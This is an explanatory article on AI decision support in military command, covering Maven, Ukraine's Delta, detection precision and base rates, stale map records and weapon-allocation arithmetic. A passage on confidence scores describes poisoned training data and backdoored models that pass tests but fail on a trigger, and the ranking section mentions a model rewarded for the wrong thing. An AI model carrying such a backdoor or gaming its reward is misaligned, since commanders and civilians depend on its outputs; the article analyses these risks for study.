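# Automated decision support in military command: perceiving, deciding, passing orders, and the time left for human checks

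## What command does and where software enters

Automated decision support in military command is the use of software, much of it now AI, to help commanders and their staffs work out what is happening, choose a response and send orders to units. Armed forces call the wider activity command and control. *Combat Operations C3I* (Orr, 1983) starts from the official US definition, which covers a designated commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces and the people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures the commander uses to exercise it. Software is part of the equipment, and the authority stays, at least formally, with the commander.

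### From a sensor report to an order

In a simplified case, a drone over enemy-held ground sends video to a US Army corps headquarters. Software trained to recognise military vehicles marks one object as a probable rocket launcher and places it on the map of the officer who directs artillery and missile fire. The officer sees a suggested priority next to the marker, along with the friendly units best able to hit the target. The officer looks at the video, checks for friendly troops and civilians nearby, picks an artillery battery and approves the strike. The software then converts the target's location and the fire order into the format the battery's computers use, and sends them. The software steps follow examples for systems of this kind in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown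 University.

The case contains three functions. Perceiving turns raw reports into a picture of where things are. Deciding uses that picture to choose among possible actions, and passing orders turns the choice into an instruction that a particular unit can carry out. Each function uses the previous one's output, so an early mistake carries through to the later ones. If a bus is mistaken for a target, the battery can receive a timely, correctly formatted order to fire at it.

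Theorists of command described this sequence long before machine learning was used in it. Joel Lawson, of the US Naval Electronic Systems Command, divided the process into five steps, which Orr sets out. Sensing gathers signals from the environment through radars, forward observers or reconnaissance photographs. Processing extracts meaning from the signals using outside knowledge, such as the patterns typical of a division headquarters. Comparing checks the result against a desired state supplied from outside the process. Deciding selects a way to move the actual state towards the desired one, and acting carries it out.

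Lawson's first two steps make up perceiving, and the next two make up deciding. Acting corresponds to passing orders for almost everyone above the level of a tank crew or a pilot because, as Orr notes, action at higher levels of command consists mostly of information and orders. The comparison step requires a desired state, which software cannot supply by itself. Even with an accurate map, a program offers no grounds for preferring one target to another until someone has entered what the commander wants. Lawson wanted to confine forecasts to the decision step, fearing that using them elsewhere would make the whole process unstable. Orr doubted that this was practical, because where forces could be next may matter more to a commander than where they are now.

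The better-known description is the loop of John Boyd, an Air Force colonel, who reduced air combat to four phases: observe, orient, decide, act. The loop is famous largely for the argument that the side that completes it faster wins, but it also simply describes what command does. Observing and orienting correspond to perceiving, and the other two phases to deciding and passing orders. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, use the loop this way, following US Marine Corps doctrine, which treats it as the basic sequence of command and control.

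Boyd's and Lawson's schemes remain useful for locating software in the command process, but they are a poor guide to how commanders think. *Rethinking OODA* (2009) argues that Boyd's loop has fallen behind modern theories of cognition. It proposes a different cycle (critique, explore, compare, adapt), which starts from the mental model the commander formed during planning. If that is right, a commander reading a machine's report already has expectations about what it will contain.

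### What counts as a decision support system

An AI decision support system is software that gathers data and gives commanders and staff information, options or draft orders, which they can accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote intricate decision trees by hand and gradually added expert knowledge to them. With machine learning, developers now train a system on large amounts of data, and it picks up patterns that nobody has written down as rules.

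A plain database stores records and returns the ones a user asks for, while a decision support system also adds a judgement about them. The difference can be small. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli military system, as essentially a database of people, but each entry carries a score for how likely the person is to pose a threat, which makes Lavender a decision support system. The software flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack.

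Unlike decision-support software, an autonomous weapon can act on its own output. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that this definition is based on the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology. No international forum has agreed on a definition, though *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls the US one the most commonly cited and describes autonomy as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no property. The software in the corps headquarters also selected a target, in a sense, but nothing would have happened if the officer had walked away from the screen.

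Automatic air defence systems control weapons more directly than decision support systems do. Patriot and Aegis, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves once operators switch on their automatic mode. People decide in advance about a whole class of targets, whereas a decision support system presents each recommendation to a person.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike should itself count as a weapon system if it can do so without an operator. They think the directive's wording already allows this, but that readers apply it to the drone or missile and overlook the program that commands it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the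 directive within 90 days, which created an opportunity to write their view into it. Software that waits for approval would still fall outside their definition, but changing one setting so that it no longer waits could turn a decision support system into a weapon system under that definition.

### Six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single clear definition of an AI decision support system in the literature and instead describe it as a system that performs six functions.

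| Function | What the software does | Example | Part of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and connects data of many kinds, from sensor reports and weather to briefings and social media, in a continuously updated knowledge base | Adding a new data stream in the middle of an operation | Perceiving |
| Generate | Produces information and suggestions that fit one user's role | Naming the units most likely to run short of ammunition, with options for resupply | Perceiving and deciding |
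| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | Rearranging a process so that several steps run in parallel | Deciding |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Formatting and sending a fire order after a person approves it | Passing orders |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the knowledge base | Filtering data by classification, or for users with little bandwidth | Perceiving, across several headquarters |
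| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Sending target assignments to the artillery's own command software | Perceiving and passing orders |

The CSET study does not assign the functions to parts of command, and some fit more than one. The same function generates both a list of likely threats, which belongs to perceiving, and a ranked list of batteries that could hit them, which is already a good part of a decision. Interfacing moves information in both directions. The Army's version of Maven, the main US system, reads the state of artillery units from the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the program that the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery, and sends fire orders back through it. Staff therefore don't have to retype coordinates, which is slow and prone to error.

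The enabling function also affects supervision. If users can redesign a workflow so that its steps run strictly in sequence or in parallel, then the point at which a human reviews the work depends partly on how they configure it.

The list also covers more than older accounts of decision support. Wood and colleagues place such systems in the first three phases of Boyd's loop, where they build a coherent picture from scattered data, then generate and rank courses of action (candidate plans). Automating and interfacing extend the software into the fourth phase. The same product that suggested the battery also delivers the order to it, so fewer people handle the information.

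### Kill chains and loops

The kill chain is soldiers' name for the sequence of steps in an attack, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. How long it takes depends on when planners learn of the target. Deliberate targeting is for targets known early enough to go through the regular planning cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that this cycle lasts 72 hours for air strikes, so three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike even when everything works. Dynamic targeting is for targets that nobody anticipated, and it uses a small number of aircraft that commanders keep on alert.

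Some cases fit neither process well. Dozens of planned targets may suddenly become urgent, leaving too many for the alert aircraft to handle and too little time to go through the cycle. One of the two authors saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Such delays are a large part of the military case for decision support. They also give people days to notice a mistake, time they don't have with a fleeting target like the rocket launcher.

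Several terms describe the person's place in the sequence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene. The Pentagon uses different terms, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. Full autonomy is called "human out of the loop".

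Even officers who work in this field have misread the policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said the policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this "simply wrong". The paper appeared before the directive was revised in 2023.

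These terms suit weapons better than decision support. The officer in the corps headquarters is in the loop for the strike, but nobody approves the software's result for every frame in which it marked nothing, or for every battery it left off the list. Simonetti and Tripodi expected automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while the decision itself would still require human judgement. That may well describe current practice, but the person is then deciding from a picture they did not assemble.

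### Earlier command software

The United States has spent more than thirty years trying to build intelligent tools for commanders, with "relatively little success", according to Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer for AI and data strategy, and Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory. Their assessment, written for West Point's Modern War Institute, is more credible because both favour AI in command.

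Their list begins with the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a sprawling collection of programs that several agencies worked on from the Cuban Missile Crisis until the mid-1990s. In the late 1990s an Army laboratory experimented with CADET, which turned sketches of a course of action into a synchronisation matrix, the chart that shows which unit does what and when. The developers of Command Post of the Future explored AI features but never managed to include them. A project called PAL led to Apple's assistant Siri but had no direct effect on military command. The Automated Planning Framework, an add-on to the Army's command post software, followed in the 2010s and guides a staff through its planning procedure. Soldiers ended up mostly with tools that collect and display information and help people plan together. These saved some manual labour but left the analysis to the staff.

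Hawkins and Kott give several reasons. Training and doctrine continued to teach manual methods, so soldiers used them in battle. When computing power or a network connection might fail, people choose a more dependable tool over one that needs either. Programs built on rules from human experts were limited by the experts' narrowness and worked badly in novel situations, while machine learning needed large amounts of data from relevant scenarios. Often the data did not exist in usable form. For example, a planner might want the fuel level of each vehicle, but no system recorded it. Nor had anyone put military doctrine into a form a computer could apply, so a program could propose plans that were unworkable in the field.

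Bondar and Mande blame the way the Pentagon organises such work. They argue that American programs start from a grand integrating concept and spend years pushing it down towards users. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, grew from the bottom up. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and it gained live video, secure messaging and other applications as wartime needs arose. The comparison is suggestive, but Bondar and Mande concede that Ukraine could build from scratch and the United States cannot. The missing-data explanation has stronger support, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reached it independently in 2026. They studied ammunition resupply and air mission planning, and found that writing the software was the smaller problem in both. Much of the necessary information was in slides and spreadsheets that individual units kept for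 themselves.

### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the exception to this record, at least in adoption. It grew out of Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon effort to apply AI to drone video. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the system in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting work, which it did with a much smaller staff than such work had once required.

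Maven brings together data that separate systems used to hold. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists object detection from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Users see much of this on a digital map. An official Marine Corps message describes the platform as government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that the system had also integrated Anthropic's language model, Claude.

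Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put the number of active users at 20,000. By early 2026 every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, had licences. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. These counts come from officials who promote the system, and they don't show how often people use it or for which decisions.

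In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A memo of 9 March 2026 from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed officials to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable funding, by the end of September. The memo also put the Army in charge of all Maven contracts. On 1 October the Marine Corps extended Maven access to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its licence covers.

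Maven's uses have widened along with its user base. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Bondar and Mande are less convinced that Maven has ended the fragmentation. The Navy and the Air Force each have their own command network program, and the Army is developing another despite its Maven contract. They also point out that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, so it shows what the sensors have found. Commanders need more than that from a common operating picture, the shared display of where friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians are believed to be, if they are to plan missions, keep aircraft out of each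 other's way and direct thousands of drones in real time. Army units also told CSIS that they were still struggling with poorly suited versions of the Android Tactical Assault Kit, the map software that soldiers carry on handheld devices.

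## Perceiving: turning sensor data into a picture of the battlefield

Several programs, and usually several people, help produce a symbol on a commander's map, though it looks like a single fact. The officer in the corps headquarters saw a marker for a probable rocket launcher, which might have been based on a few seconds of drone video, an intercepted radio signal and a satellite image from the same morning. Each processing step makes this material easier to use and leaves some of it out.

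### From the camera to the map

The process begins with collecting sensor data. A drone's camera covers one patch of ground at a time, and its video arrives with the aircraft's position, the camera angle and the time. Ground outside the frame is missing from the later steps, so an empty stretch of map can mean that no enemy is there or that nobody has looked. Footage can also go unwatched. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the video. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told the think tank in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images.

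Computer vision software detects and classifies objects in images. For each video frame, a model returns a set of boxes, each with a class, such as "rocket launcher", and a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the model on images in which people have marked the objects. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a 2026 book on Project Maven, says that one algorithm requires perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

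Someone also has to set a threshold, and the screen shows only boxes that score above it. If the threshold is 0.6, a launcher under a camouflage net that scores 0.55 never appears, although no person has rejected it. The second-best class is usually hidden too. A model may give 0.62 to "launcher" and 0.35 to "fuel tanker", but the officer sees only the label "launcher".

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson is the main public source on how Project Maven worked in practice. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately. They often found an object in one frame and missed it in the next, so the markers flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The shape of the marker mattered too, because a solid blob could cover something on a person's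 shoulder that might be a weapon, while a box left it visible.

The box gives the launcher's position in the image, but artillery needs its position on the ground. Software calculates this from the aircraft's position, the camera angle and the height of the terrain, all of which contain some error. The map symbol therefore marks the centre of an area in which the launcher probably stands. A coordinate also doesn't show how it was produced, so a valid one can be for the wrong place. Manson told Hendrix that in Afghanistan in 2001, US forces called in a strike with a device whose battery then ran out. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans who had called for it.

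Data fusion combines reports from different sources about the same object. Suppose an intercept places a launcher unit's radio 500 metres from the box, ten minutes earlier. The software, or an analyst, compares distance, time and type to judge whether both reports concern one vehicle. A mistake can mean counting two launchers as one, or one launcher twice. Reports need matching constantly, because US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts without such systems spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The time saved helps with checking if staff use it for analysis.

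After the merger, the officer sees one symbol with one location and one type. The symbol does not show whether the reports disagreed, even if the intercept would have fitted a command vehicle equally well, or how independent the sources were. If the analyst who wrote up the intercept had already watched the drone video, the two reports partly repeat each other, and treating each as confirming the other overstates the evidence.

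Tracking software links detections over time into the path of one object. It predicts where a launcher, for example, should be next and looks for a new detection near that point. If the launcher drives into a wood and a lorry comes out on the other side, the track may continue with the lorry. The map then shows an unbroken line still labelled as the launcher, unless the display separates observed stretches from predicted ones.

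Labelling adds information that the image does not contain. "Launcher" describes a vehicle's shape, but "hostile" depends on who owns it. Maven lets people validate the software's labels, but later readers can see only that someone accepted a label, not how carefully that person looked. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

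The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took on Maven's computer-vision work in 2022, labels some of its products to show their origin. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) for products that no human had touched, Breaking Defense reported. The label is lost if someone copies only the coordinates into another program.

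The last steps are storage and display. A stored record can keep links to the video and to every contributing report, and some of Manson's sources argued that tagging all data in this way could make targeting more accountable. But video takes up far more space than coordinates, so an organisation may delete it first, and the officer may lack clearance for the intercept. Information also loses detail as it moves up the hierarchy. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, a paper from NATO's centre for command and control, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues write that staff must distil data to the essentials without excluding relevant facts. This is hard because staff can't foresee every question a commander will ask.

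Maven's screen marks potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue ones, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). A symbol based on one blurred frame can look as definite as one based on three sensors. Language models are now applied to these detections too. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that they can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. False detections then become part of the pattern, and someone reading a written summary is one step further from the images.

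### Precision, recall and rare targets

Three quantities describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real targets it finds. The false alarm rate is the share of other objects it wrongly marks as targets. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, which is what matters to an officer looking at one symbol.

Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are rocket launchers. Its recall is 90%, so it finds 90 launchers and misses 10. Its false alarm rate is 1%, so it also marks 99 of the 9,900 other objects as launchers. The officer therefore receives 189 alerts, of which 90 are correct, a precision of 48%.

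The detector's precision is much lower than many people would expect from its specifications. Harmless objects outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so mistaking even a small percentage of them for launchers produces many false alerts. The share of correct alerts falls further as launchers become rarer, even if the software stays the same.

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
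|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | about 100 | 0.9% |

In general, if p is the share of real targets among all objects, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Statisticians call p the base rate. It depends on the battlefield, not the software, so no developer can promise a precision without knowing where the customer will use the detector. On a test set in which half the objects are launchers, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99%. Precision can also fall during a successful campaign, because strikes remove the real launchers while the lorries that resemble them remain.

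"Accuracy", the word that officials and journalists use most, can mean any of these quantities. If it means the share of all 10,000 objects that the software classifies correctly, the detector scores 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a program would score by never raising an alert.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed targets. A stricter setting might lower recall to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.2%. The officer would then get 70 true alerts and about 20 false ones, which is far easier to work with, but 30 launchers would be missing from the map instead of 10. The right setting depends on how a headquarters uses the alerts, since it can tolerate many false ones when directing a second drone but not when nominating targets.

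A second sensor helps more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If a radar with the same recall and false alarm rate re-examined all 189 objects, it would confirm 81 of the launchers and about one of the false alerts, so nearly 99% of the doubly confirmed objects would be real. But if 30 of the 99 false alerts were dummy launchers good enough to fool the radar too, the figure would drop to about 73%. Fusion is powerful, but its benefit depends on the sensors' errors being independent, and the finished symbol does not show whether they are.

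### Project Maven's detection record

Project Maven began in April 2017. By 2019, US drones had gathered more than 4 million hours of video in the Middle East, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. For an early demonstration, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared.

Training data was an immediate obstacle. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old footage but could not use it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial labelling firms did the work with varying success. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

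Early results varied widely. In December 2017 the team deployed an algorithm to the Middle East to analyze video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported that after a week the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. In Somalia, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it, but they started using it again after a contractor helped them adjust it. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Yet more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, as Kraus recounts.

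These figures come from different places and may not conflict. A single detector could produce both if 80% was the share of objects the algorithm classified correctly and the Somali figure was the share of alerts that were wrong. The raid also shows why a unit might keep a tool with poor precision. One correct alert about a hidden person can be worth many wrong ones, as long as somebody checks the alerts before acting.

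Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert performed worse when the surroundings changed. Their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in early 2022, they failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%, Manson told The Wire China.

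This can happen to any image-recognition model, because it learns whatever distinguishes the marked objects in its training images, and that can include the colour of the ground behind them. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a mismatch between training images and new ones, and they usually remedy it by collecting new examples. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that Maven's staff gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon retrain their algorithms overnight. The scores recovered, but only after some time, and such a delay is most harmful in the opening days of a war.

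By May 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, a name that avoided the word "target". The packages often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its record day. Later upgrades helped Ukraine find mobile missile launchers and air defence radars, according to Saul David's review of Manson's book in the Literary Review. A Ukrainian officer called the effect "huge". These reports suggest the packages were useful, but they do not measure precision, because the number shared does not show how many were labelled correctly.

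There is even less public evidence for 2025 and 2026. The NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", as Whitworth had already claimed in 2024. No published test scores from these two years appear to support this claim. The comparison with humans is also doubtful, because Manson found that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly for lack of a human baseline. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, the agency's director named the speed of inference, meaning how quickly it runs data through its models, as the best measure of a year, but that speed measures throughput, not accuracy. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that Whitworth spoke in May 2025 of sifting through millions of detections a day. If only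 1% of one million daily detections were wrong, there would still be 10,000 errors a day.

The most recent specific evidence concerns ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". Some drone boats carry a single camera, and a splash of seawater on its lens can interrupt tracking. The older percentages from the Philippines and Ukraine are a poor guide to current models, which have had years of additional data, but they show that a good score in one theatre is weak evidence of performance in another. Almost all of this detail comes from one reporter's interviews, and Kraus suggests that some of the reporter's sources may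 have given her a curated view.

### High scores and wrong answers

A confidence score is the number a model assigns to a class, based on how closely the image resembles what it learned in training. Only testing can show whether the score can be read as a probability. Developers collect all test detections with a score near 0.9 and count how many are correct. If about nine in ten are, the model is calibrated at that level.

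Calibration holds for conditions like those of the test. A model that has learned ten types of vehicle has to divide its scores among those types, even when the object belongs to none of them. It may therefore label an unfamiliar crane lorry with its boom folded back as a launcher, with a score of 0.95. Unless the developers have added a way to flag unfamiliar objects, this score looks the same as a well-founded 0.95. Launcher scores calibrated on a test set full of launchers will also be too high in a region with hardly any, because the base rate is lower there.

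Poor imagery often produces low scores, which give the user some warning. Deception is more dangerous because a successful decoy, such as an inflatable launcher with the shape, size and colour the model learned to look for, produces a high score. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists other methods. An adversary can feed false signals to the sensors during an operation. It can also corrupt the training data beforehand so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour, or tamper with the model so that it works normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced AI models, but the memo presents them as plausible risks for military systems, not as documented events.

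The memo's illustrative target list gives a confidence level and the sources beside each entry. This is better than a symbol alone, but a single level doesn't show what the confidence refers to. The software may assign very high confidence to an object being a truck, fairly high confidence to its location and low confidence to its belonging to the enemy. An officer needs to see these judgements separately because correcting each one would take a different kind of evidence.

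### Delta and the shared picture

Ukraine's Delta is broader than a detection program. It began as a map made by volunteers and became an official platform of the Defence Ministry, which developed it with NATO partners and introduced it across the armed forces in February 2023. Commanders combine what it displays with other intelligence to decide where to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear how often units used Delta and with what results.

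A picture of this kind depends on many contributors. A brigade can see what its neighbour's drones found an hour ago without telephoning anyone. With more people reading the picture, someone is more likely to notice a wrong entry, but also more likely to act on it. Two units may report the same launcher from different angles and create two symbols, or one unit's "possible launcher" may become a plain "launcher" when another re-enters it. It is harder to organise responsibility for deleting entries than for reporting them, because the drone crew that found the launcher has every reason to enter it quickly but may have moved to another sector by the time the launcher leaves.

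Griselda, an AI-based Ukrainian system, collects information from satellites, drones, social networks, media and hacked enemy databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, wrote in 2023 that users receive information 28 seconds after it appears in the system. That figure excludes any delay before the information enters Griselda, so a photograph from a social network may already be a day old by then.

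### Records that have gone stale

Many errors on a map are entries that were correct when recorded but are now out of date. For example, a drone films a launcher at 9:00, and the model correctly identifies it with a score of 0.95. The launcher then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour. By 9:40 it could be almost 27 kilometres away, but the record still shows the old position and the same score, because the model calculated the score from one image and later events don't change it. An officer using the map at 9:40 needs to know whether the launcher is still there, but the score only covers what the object was.

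Designers can deal with this fairly well for vehicles. The display can fade a symbol as it ages, draw a growing circle around the last known position or remove the symbol after a set time. Buildings are harder, because they stay where they are while their use changes. A barracks may become a clinic without its roof changing shape. A new satellite image would then produce another high-confidence detection of the same building and seem to confirm the old label. But the evidence of the building's purpose, which came from an informant, an intercept or a document years earlier, is out of date. Van Rijn and colleagues warn that raw data is easily misinterpreted unless analysts place it in the context of the mission and its surroundings.

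NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is the classic case of a target being checked against outdated data. According to the US government, planners had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong location. The databases used to check the target should have exposed the error, but they still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996.

Time stamps are the obvious safeguard against outdated data, but a record can have several, showing when the observation was made, when it was entered and when the record was last edited. If a program merges an old record with a new one, or copies it to another headquarters, the display may show the most recent stamp, so an observation from 2019 can appear under today's date. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can pass directly into decisions on the use of force even where a person formally remains in control.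 Updating the database more often does not solve this by itself, because software can refresh a record every few seconds without anyone confirming what it contains.

### Checking one symbol

To check the launcher on the corps headquarters' map, a reviewer would start with the video, including the seconds before and after the frame that triggered the alert, and then read the detection record, which gives the model version, the score and the second-best class. The reviewer would then have to open each report that the software merged into the symbol to find out when its author made the observation and whether the report drew on the others. The track history shows whether a sensor followed the launcher continuously or the software bridged a gap. For a building, the reviewer would also need the original evidence of its use, the date someone last confirmed that use, and the area's entry in the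 no-strike list. The reviewer would need a new image to prove that the launcher is still in place, because the stored records can't show that.

Nobody appears to have published timings for such a check, so these are rough estimates. A glance at the image inside the box takes a few seconds. Going through the linked records might take five minutes if they all open from one screen, or hours if another headquarters holds the intercept or the reviewer lacks clearance for it. Getting a new image takes minutes if a drone is overhead. Otherwise, the reviewer has to wait for a free aircraft or the next satellite pass.

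Checking the 189 alerts from the worked example at five minutes each would keep one person busy for almost 16 hours, and 99 of the alerts would be false. The 267 points of interest from the XVIII Airborne Corps's record day would take about 22 hours, or little more than an hour each for 20 people, the size of the corps's targeting cell in later exercises. The number of targets alone therefore need not rule out a proper check. But a launcher that fires and leaves within five minutes would be gone by the time the reviewer had finished.

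## Deciding: generating and ranking options

Suppose the officer in the corps headquarters has checked the marker and is satisfied that it shows a rocket launcher. The map shows other targets, ammunition is limited, and the commander wants a plan for the next day. Software can rank the targets, divide the ammunition among them or draft the plan. Each job uses a different kind of calculation, so a reviewer has to look for errors in different places.

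### Ranking by rules and learned scores

A ranking program uses facts about each item in a list to compute a single score, then sorts the list by score. In a rule-based program, people choose the facts and their weights. For example, staff might rate each target from 0 to 10 for threat and for how easy it is to hit, then weight threat at 0.7 and ease at 0.3. A launcher rated 9 for threat and 3 for ease scores 7.2, and a fuel depot rated 5 and 9 scores 6.2. With equal weights, the launcher would score 6 and the depot 7, reversing their order. The weights represent the commander's priorities, even if a programmer entered them months earlier.

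With learned scores, developers give the program past cases along with the decisions or outcomes they want it to reproduce. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores match those cases. The program can weigh many more facts than a staff could by hand, but nobody can look inside it and find a weight of 0.7 labelled "threat". David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that a targeting model trained on historical information will be biased towards it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe another possible failure, in which developers accidentally reward the wrong thing and the system learns to rank low-value targets that are easy to confirm above valuable ones. The effect would resemble raising the weight on ease in the example above, but nobody would have chosen to raise it.

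The officer sees an ordered list, perhaps with the scores beside it. The ranks alone don't show how close the scores are. Two targets that score 7.2 and 7.1 rank first and second, just as they would if they scored 7.2 and 3.0. With scores of 7.2 and 7.1, a slightly different rating from one analyst could have reversed the order.

### Dividing scarce weapons

When items compete for the same resources, the best use of one weapon depends on where the others go, so sorting the items is not enough. An optimisation program takes in the available resources, the tasks, an estimate of how well each resource would do each task, a value for each outcome and any limits the staff set. It then searches the possible assignments of resources to tasks for the one with the highest total value.

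Take a small defensive case. Three interceptors are available against two incoming missiles, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying the missile it is fired at. Missile A is heading for something the staff have valued at 10, and missile B for something valued at 4. If *a* interceptors go to A and *b* to B, and their failures are independent, then

expected loss = 10 × 0.3^*a* + 4 × 0.3^*b*.

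With two interceptors on A and one on B, A gets through with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and B with a probability of 0.3. The expected loss is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1, the lowest of the four ways to use all three interceptors at once.

| Interceptors on A and B | Expected loss if B's target is worth 4 | Expected loss if it is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 4.27 | 40.27 |
| 2 and 1 | **2.10** | 12.90 |
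| 1 and 2 | 3.36 | **6.60** |
| 0 and 3 | 10.11 | 11.08 |

Now suppose B is heading for a building that the database lists as a warehouse. Several hundred evacuees moved in last week, and the staff would value the building at 40 if they knew. The best plan is then one interceptor on A and two on B. The program still recommends two on A and calculates an expected loss of 2.1. The true expected loss of that plan is 12.9, nearly twice that of the best plan.

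The ranked list looks equally sound in both cases, so the commander could not tell them apart from the screen. Repeating the arithmetic would give the same answer. Whoever checks the ranking has to examine the inputs, which here means asking who valued B's target at 4, when, and on what evidence.

This check can be fairly quick because the recommendation stays the same as long as B's target is worth between 0.9 and 10. The reviewer needs to know only whether the value is in that range, not whether it is 4 or 6. A display could show those two limits next to the recommendation. Without them, a reviewer can't tell which of perhaps a hundred inputs matter to the result.

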